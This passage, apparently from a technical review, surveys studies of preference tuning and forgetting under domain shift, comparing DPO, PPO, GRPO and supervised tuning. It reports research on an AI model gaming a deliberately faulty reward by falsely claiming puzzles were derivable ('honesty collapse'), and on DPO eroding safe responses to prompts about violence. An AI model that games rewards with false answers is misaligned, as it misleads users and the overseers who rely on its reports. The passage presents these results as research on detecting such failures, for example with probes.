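*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and more methods, and included the pretrained models. It distinguishes offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of responses, from online or on-policy methods, which learn from responses the current policy generates. DPO, which produced the implicit reward models discussed earlier, is offline, while PPO and GRPO are on-policy. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred Llama 3.1 8B's output to a human-written summary when all the training data came from Reddit.

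| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

The DPO and GRPO policies did almost equally well on news, but DPO had a larger gap between Reddit posts and news. Karouzos and colleagues see DPO's large gap as overspecialization, and take GRPO's small gap as a sign that on-policy training prevents it. But DPO's gap is larger because it did far better on Reddit posts, so the gap doesn't show that DPO lost an ability that GRPO kept. PPO's negative gap isn't good evidence of robustness either, because PPO made the supervised model 15 points worse on the posts it trained on. All four methods improved on the pretrained model's news summaries by at least 20 points.

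The ranking also depended on the model. With OLMo 3 7B and only Reddit data, DPO's gap was at most about 1 point, while GRPO's was 8.3. When the supervised stage included news articles, the gaps grew to 20.9 points for DPO and 16.6 for GRPO.

The gaps were much smaller when models trained only on engineering questions were tested on cooking questions, partly because of the judge. These models often answered in the style of an engineer, and the standard judge accepted this. Instructing the judge to consider the conventions of cooking lowered the DPO model's win rate from 61.5 to 57.6 percent.

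The training data mattered more than the choice of method. For each news article, Karouzos and colleagues used a larger model's summary as the preferred response and the original human summary as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised the win rate on news to 78.5 percent, and one tenth of the pairs worked about as well as all of them. When they built pairs from Reddit posts in the same way, the win rate was only 62.9 percent. The larger model wrote the preferred summaries in both cases, so most of the gain came from training on news. This fits the faulty-data view, in which a policy fails on news because its training pairs contain none.

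Offline training on the larger model's news summaries also made the new summaries more uniform, a drawback the judge did not penalize. The diversity score for meaning fell to 0.07 or 0.08, compared with 0.46 after supervised tuning on Reddit. A stock sequence of phrases beginning with "The article discusses" appeared in about 10 percent of both the new summaries and the larger model's own, compared with only 0.2 percent of the human ones.

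In one safety experiment, a preference method undid some of the effect of earlier training. After supervised tuning on a larger model's answers, 95.6 percent of OLMo's responses to prompts about violence were safe. DPO on the same kind of data then lowered this to 63.1 percent. Two other offline methods, KTO and ORPO, kept the rate above 95 percent, so offline training alone can't explain the drop.

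### Why on-policy training forgets less

A policy can improve on one task while getting worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under supervised tuning and GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty.

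Gentler training causes less forgetting whatever the method, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. With reinforcement learning, performance on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised tuning, it fell, and in mathematics even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop.

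Their explanation is that many policies can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60 percent of the time, gives correct answer A 30 percent of the time and gives correct answer B 10 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning samples from these answers and rewards A and B equally. In the ideal case, it removes the wrong answers and keeps A and B in their original proportions, 75 and 25 percent. The KL divergence from the starting model is then ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. If a supervised dataset contains only answer B, the model has to learn to give B every time. The resulting policy is also always right, but its divergence is larger, at ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

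Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest perfect policy if the reward is binary and the set of possible policies has a simple geometric form. The set of policies a neural network can represent generally doesn't have that form, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

The study compared four methods on the science questions to find which part of reinforcement learning matters. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, an offline relative of DPO that trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from other models, behaved like supervised tuning. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own responses, not from learning what to avoid. The SimPO result is the study's most direct evidence about offline preference methods, although the pairs recorded correctness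 rather than human preferences.

They also tested which measurements predict forgetting, using a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even after learning to recognize clothes as well. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measurement explained.

| Change measured | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, from old policy to new | 0.96 |
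| KL divergence on the new task, from new policy to old | 0.93 |
| Size of weight change (best measure) | 0.58 |
| Distance the hidden states moved (best measure) | 0.55 |

Supervised tuning did better than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues used labels chosen to minimize KL divergence. This is good evidence that the answers a model learns to give matter more than the training algorithm. In the language models, KL divergence explained less of the variation (R² = 0.71).

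Shenfeld and colleagues compared the hidden states of language models on Wikipedia paragraphs before and after tuning. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised tuning, measured with a variant of CKA based on each text's nearest neighbors. Supervised tuning, which caused more forgetting, also moved the features more. But in the small network, two runs could move the features equally far and cause different amounts of forgetting, so distance alone was a poor guide, as it was in the reward model experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know how a larger KL divergence on the new task disrupts old abilities.

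These experiments checked correctness automatically. A policy that trains on its own responses can still over-optimize against a learned reward model, as in the GRM experiments.

### Studies that qualify the explanation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) confirmed the main result in *Retaining by Doing* with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, again with rewards for correct answers. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to this result, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The penalty in J therefore seems to affect a policy's robustness less than the source of its training responses does.

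Supervised tuning on correct answers generated by the starting model was not enough to prevent forgetting. Forgetting fell substantially when Chen and colleagues generated new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch. Training data can thus be slightly out of date and still protect old abilities, and generating it once per epoch takes much less compute than sampling at every step.

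Chen and colleagues' analysis of a toy model shows that reinforcement learning does not always preserve old behavior better than supervised tuning. They represented a policy as a bell curve over a single number and trained it to cover a new target. When the policy had one peak, supervised tuning lost less of the old peak than reinforcement learning did (an overlap loss of 0.64 compared with 0.70). When the policy had two peaks, supervised tuning shifted probability from the old peak to the target, with an overlap loss of 0.12, while reinforcement learning moved the second peak and left the old one largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the second case because these models already contain many kinds of behavior.

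Policies can move about the same distance during training but forget different amounts. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares training runs by the distance between the responses models generate before and after training. This distance was almost the same for a supervised run (0.01093) and a run of on-policy distillation (0.01092), in which a model generates responses and learns from a teacher's feedback on them. But the supervised model kept 83 percent of its earlier performance, while the distilled model kept 95 percent. A reinforcement learning run that moved about as far forgot almost nothing. The experiment was small, but it supports the idea that forgetting depends on which responses a model trains on as well as how far it moves.

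Another objection concerns the supervised models used as the baseline. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of a Llama and a Qwen model on a card game in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the unfamiliar test.

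Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in supervised tuning, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for the Llama model, and then declined. Loss on familiar games kept falling, so a developer who watched only that loss would have missed the decline. Subsequent reinforcement learning recovered much of the lost accuracy but never exceeded the early peak. It also worked only when it started between about checkpoints 420 and 1,200. Before that, the model gave too few correct answers for the reward to be informative, and after that, its answers varied too little. Comparing reinforcement learning with the last supervised checkpoint can therefore make it seem to add new robustness when it is restoring accuracy lost during supervised tuning.

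Jin and colleagues then examined the weight matrices. Each matrix stretches its input along certain directions. Training hardly changed the amount of stretching but rotated the directions, and the rotation tracked the loss and recovery of accuracy. A short period of reinforcement learning could restore the lost ability, which suggests that supervised tuning had changed how the model used its knowledge without removing it.

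### Lost information or changed behavior

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du (2025) compared the hidden states of base models with those of their tuned versions and found that tuning changed the representation of some concepts more than others. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in both, and the base model's direction could influence the tuned model. The direction for refusing a request had changed, and the base model's version had only a limited effect on the tuned model.

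Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a case in which behavior clearly got worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, each with facts, rules and a goal. The model had to decide whether the goal followed from the facts and rules. It could answer "derivable" with a proof or "underivable" with a list of everything that did follow, and a program could check either answer.

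The reward was deliberately faulty. A valid proof scored 1, but the answer "derivable" without one still scored b. The answer "underivable" scored r with a correct list and 0 if the list had a mistake. Before reinforcement learning, 77 percent of the model's lists were correct on puzzles with proofs two levels deep. If r equals b, an honest attempt at an underivable puzzle scores 0.77b on average, while the false answer "derivable" always scores b, so training with GRPO favors the false answer. In runs where this incentive was strong enough, honesty collapsed, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as giving the right verdict on at most 20 percent of underivable puzzles.

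To test whether the collapsed models could still tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones, they fitted a linear probe to one layer's hidden states before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged afterward. Le and colleagues' probes of reward models lacked this comparison with the earlier model. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random derivable puzzle scores higher than a random underivable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99 in the ten collapsed runs that started from the model for two-level puzzles.

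However, the probe's yes-or-no classifications had become unreliable. With its original cutoff, it classified 55 to 98 percent of underivable puzzles as derivable. Training had shifted the scores, so the old cutoff could fail even though the probe still separated the two groups. Suppose underivable puzzles first score about −2 and derivable ones about 2, with the cutoff at 0. If training moves the two groups to 1 and 4, both score above the old cutoff, but a cutoff of 2.5 still separates them. In runs that ended with an honest policy, the original cutoff remained 91 to 99.6 percent accurate.

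The distortion theory predicts something similar when a head that fits the old features receives changed ones. Here, though, moving the cutoff would have repaired most of the damage, because the direction still separated the two kinds of puzzle. Four runs with a reward just below the point where honesty normally survives also recovered without help, falling to 6–48 percent honest and then rising to 68–85 percent as the model got better at writing correct lists. A policy's behavior can therefore get much worse while the information it needs stays readable in its hidden states.

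The result may not extend far beyond this setting. The probe findings come from one small model and one artificial task. The model had already had supervised training on that task, and the test puzzles were similar to the training puzzles. Valid proofs still received more reward than unsupported claims, so it remained useful for the model to track which statements follow from which. It might lose information that no longer helps it earn reward. Most importantly, a program checked the answers, whereas in RLHF the reward comes from a model of human preferences that makes errors of its own.

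Bottman and Oblomkov describe related work that supports the same conclusion but suggests that a fixed probe won't always work. Shi and colleagues (2026) found that supervised tuning made a model worse at saying "I don't know", but a probe from the base model could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Nabi (2026) found that a probe fitted after GRPO was as accurate as one fitted before it, but its direction had rotated. An old probe could therefore miss information that a new one would find.
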